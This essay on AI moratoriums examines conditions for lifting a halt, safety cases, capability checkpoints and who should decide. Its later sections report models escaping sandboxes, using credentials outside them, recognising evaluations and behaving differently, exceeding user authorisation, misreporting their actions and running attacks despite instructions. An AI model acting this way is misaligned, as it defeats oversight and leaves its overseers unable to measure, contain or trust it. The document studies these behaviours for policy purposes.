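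The drafters point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. This is a limited precedent, because nuclear weapons design is a narrow speciality that few universities have taught, while machine learning is one of the largest fields in computer science and thousands of companies use its results. Nuclear secrecy has also been hard to maintain. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

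Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen suggest a milder arrangement for experiments that need training-capable chips. Governments would set up international "scientific preserves", where researchers could use such chips for declared work that others could inspect. Alignment researchers could also test new training methods there. The preserves would be attractive targets for theft, and whoever ran them would decide whose projects to admit.

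The longer a pause lasts, the more it needs limits on research into algorithms. For a year or two, a pause could probably rely mainly on controls on chips, because even if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a frontier training run would still be too large to hide easily. Over ten or twenty years it could not, unless progress in algorithms nearly stopped. People who want a pause of several decades are therefore also asking for long-term restrictions on what scientists may study, and they have to defend those restrictions as well as the halt.

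## What would justify lifting a moratorium?

People who ask scientists to stop researching a subject for ten or twenty years should also say what would allow the work to resume. Most proposals rely on a date, a technical test, expert agreement or public consent, and many combine them.

### Dates, tests, experts and voters

A date is the easiest condition to apply, because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but it has no connection with the danger. Flu researchers who agreed to stop for 60 days in 2012 took a year to resume. It also matters whether the halt ends or continues by default on that date, because the default determines whether its supporters or its opponents have to persuade everyone else. In 1982 the whaling countries promised to assess whale stocks by 1990, but ending the halt required three-quarters of the votes, and it is still in force.

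If a moratorium ends when a technical test shows the work is safe, its length depends on the danger, and safe work can resume early. The polyoma experiment was such a test for recombinant DNA. But a test covers only the risks that somebody thought to check, and nobody can run the one that would settle how dangerous engineered flu viruses are.

Experts can weigh evidence too varied for any single test, but they can share a blind spot. The biologists at Asilomar consulted too few specialists in infectious disease, which made their rules too strict. Experts whose careers depend on resuming the research could as easily be too lenient.

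Of these conditions, only public consent addresses whether the benefits are worth the risk to the people who would bear it. It doesn't help determine how large the risk is, since voters can approve something deadly or reject something harmless.

Britain combined several conditions when it legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) with a donor's. The law had forbidden it because daughters can pass on the change. A scientific panel reviewed the evidence three times between 2011 and 2014 and found nothing to show that it was unsafe. Britain did not require proof that the technique had no unknown dangers. The regulator consulted the public, Parliament voted in 2015 to allow the treatment, and the regulator still approves each patient. Doctors announced the first eight births in 2025.

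### Dangers that no test can rule out

Suppose again that a project has an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, with 5 points coming from named harms and 3 from harms that nobody has thought of. Researchers test for every named harm with perfect tests, and the project passes. The chance of danger is now 3 in 95, or about 3.2 percent, and further testing can't lower it because there is nothing left to test for. This result may satisfy someone who stopped the project because 8 percent was too high, but testing will never satisfy someone who stopped it because of the unknown harms.

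Tests can't justify lifting a moratorium that is based only on unknown risks. It can end only if people stop asking whether an unknown danger exists and ask instead how badly it could hurt them if it does.

One way to lift a moratorium is to resume in small, reversible steps and watch for harm. Suppose a treatment causes an unforeseen harm in one patient in 1,000. If doctors treat 300 people, they have only a 26 percent chance of seeing even one case. If they treat 3,000, the chance rises to 95 percent, and three people are harmed on average. Treating a million people at once would harm about 1,000. Small steps work when harm appears quickly, somebody recognises its cause, and the step can be undone. The harms of DDT, for example, appeared slowly. An AI developer can undo the creation of a model by deleting it, as long as nobody else has a copy, but cannot undo the publication of its weights.

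Another way to justify lifting a moratorium is to limit the worst damage the research could do, as biologists did in the 1970s by using bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. This also protects against harms that nobody has imagined, but only if the barrier holds, and barriers can have unknown weaknesses too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet.

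A third approach requires the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers begin the case while designing the system and revise it until the system is retired. They list what could go wrong, show how the design prevents or limits each failure, and say how confident they are.

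Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong precaution does, but the developer only has to show that the technology is "safe enough". A good safety case also gives some protection against unknown risks, since a design with wide margins and independent barriers can survive a failure that nobody predicted.

Feakins and colleagues object that the safety cases now proposed for AI mostly argue that a model is safe to release because its developers tested it and found no problem. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An argument that rests on finding no problem fails against unknown risks. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

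A safety case for AI is hard to make even if developers start early. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that older safety cases relied on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. Nobody can yet calculate what goals training will give a model in the way that an engineer can calculate the load that will break a beam.

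If none of these methods works, a halt may have to become a ban. That is reasonable when the benefit is small and the harm could spread without limit, as with mirror bacteria, but it is a bad result if nobody chose it. People who expect a moratorium to last forever should call it a ban from the start, so that others know what they are voting on.

### What the 2025 statement would require

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell as saying this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's description makes sense by analogy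 with medicines, which nobody may sell until a regulator approves them, but the effect is still a moratorium with a heavy burden of proof.

Both conditions are needed because either could be met without the other. Voters might come to love their AI systems long before anyone can control a stronger one, and experts might agree that superintelligence is controllable while most people still don't want it. But neither condition has a threshold. It is unclear, for example, whether there is broad consensus if nine in ten AI researchers think a design is safe and the tenth expects it to kill everyone. Many of the people who know the best models also work for the companies that built them. Counting their opinions would bias the result, but excluding them would discard much of the knowledge.

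Scientists would also have to reach this consensus about something nobody had built, which they can do when they have a theory that predicts how it will behave. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, and it would keep its proposed halt in place until someone does. If this is right, the first condition is not met today, and the signatories presumably intended that.

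Measures of public buy-in depend on how the question is worded. The institute's poll found that 5 percent of American adults supported the current unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure, or who wanted fast progress with some rules, as an opponent of the race. An advocate of superintelligence could write a question equally slanted the other way. A poll of Americans also can't show that people in other countries consent.

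### Checkpoints for AI

Amodei suggests that once a model reaches a defined capability threshold, its developer should have to show evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it, according to NDTV Profit, an Indian business news service. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares this to building a skyscraper. The builders can work as fast as they like, but if the engineers find a crack in the foundations, no more floors are added until it is fixed. This would hardly delay a safe model, but would hold back a dangerous one for as long as necessary.

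Checkpoints have two known weaknesses apart from the quality of the tests. First, a developer reaches one only after building a model that is close to dangerous, and thieves could steal that model while it is on hold. Second, companies set their own thresholds. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology. In one exercise, graders estimated that specialists would have needed 15 working days to do without the model what they had done with its help, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but called such judgments "a function of vibes" because Anthropic had not said what number would have changed it.

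Crossing a capability threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release either. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company released it with added monitoring, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Models that recognise tests

A checkpoint needs one measurement of what a model can do and another of how it behaves. A model that recognises a test can make both unreliable, by doing badly on purpose to look less capable or by behaving well because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation about 89 times in 100. In each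 of the three commercial families, the newest model was best at telling them apart.

There is also evidence that models can notice a test without being asked and act on it. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, that its testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own examination of what happens inside its models. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made. The blogger complains that Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

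A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than usual, but it may also behave more recklessly because it assumes nothing is real. The best figures on the size of the effect come from robots. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of how safely AI models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole gap, a test that the model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But the gap could also arise because the most obviously staged dangers are the easiest to avoid, and the researchers found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it decided that the testers wanted the liquid poured, and poured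 it.

Anthropic's results allow another check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model broke out of a deliberately weak sandbox by using files or credentials left outside it. Beside them stand the shares of audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice:

| Model | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox | Test awareness shaped a choice |
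|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Test awareness affected Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 about equally, but Mythos 5.1 broke out six times as often. So better recognition of tests probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, although the two columns come from different tests. Anthropic still says the growing suspicion makes its models' behavior in the real world harder to predict.

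Failing a safety test can justify stopping a model even when passing it would be poor grounds for going ahead. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after finding in its own tests that the model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company didn't need to know whether the model had recognised the tests, because the model had failed them either way.

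NDTV Profit reports that Amodei considers limits on training computers easier to get around than assessments of behaviour. The evidence on test awareness is a reason to doubt that, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour but can't hide 100,000 chips from an inspector. Amodei accepts that powerful models may evade assessments and that testing has to improve.

Some safety evidence doesn't require trusting the model. AISI researchers have sketched two safety cases, one arguing that a model can't carry out a cyberattack and the other that safeguards would stop a model that tried to do harm. The first kind of argument stops holding as models improve. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran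 supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The second kind relies on monitors and sandboxes, which newer models are getting better at evading.

Current methods could support a checkpoint for a narrow, specified property, such as whether a particular sandbox can contain a model that testers have told to escape, provided the model really tries. They could not support the consensus the statement requires, that superintelligence "will be done safely". AISI calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question", so the problem of unknown risks remains unsolved.

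### Who should decide

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The participants at Asilomar were judging the safety of work that many of them wanted to do, and they left out military uses, human genetic engineering and the question of who would profit. Defenders reply that only specialists could design the containment, and that a meeting of a few days could not have settled the future of genetics. The scientists were also stricter than the danger turned out to require, which counts in their favour.

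That defence covers the technical question much better than the social ones. It is also weaker for AI. The scientists of 1975 risked delaying their careers, while the people who now decide whether a frontier model is safe enough run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz asks who will audit the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, and who will decide whether they are good enough. He thinks a company that wanted to game such a report probably could. Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety practices was no longer sufficient and that governments had to play a larger role.

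Experts are the right people to estimate how likely a harm is and whether a safeguard works, but they have no special authority over how much risk other people should accept. An expert panel can separate these questions by publishing its estimate, its disagreements and its members' financial interests, and leaving others to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A legislature can make the decision to lift a moratorium binding, and voters can remove legislators for it, which is why Parliament's vote gave mitochondrial donation a legitimacy that the scientific reviews could not. But legislatures are slow, companies lobby them, and no national legislature can consent to a worldwide risk for other countries. They also tend to write rules that are hard to change, while new evidence can make a checkpoint obsolete within months. A law could instead set who decides, what evidence they must see and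 what happens if they fail to agree, and leave the technical thresholds to a regulator.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question, hear experts from all sides and make recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 members before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Members can weigh values without worrying about re-election, but the assembly depends on whoever picks the experts and usually cannot enforce its conclusions.

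When Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in 1976, the city appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to advise it. After months of hearings, they recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the city council agreed in early 1977. The residents understood the argument and didn't demand proof that nothing could go wrong. But scientists could describe both the danger and the containment to them, and an assembly on superintelligence would have to decide without those descriptions. The most useful thing it could settle in advance is therefore how much unmeasured risk people are willing to accept, and for what benefits.
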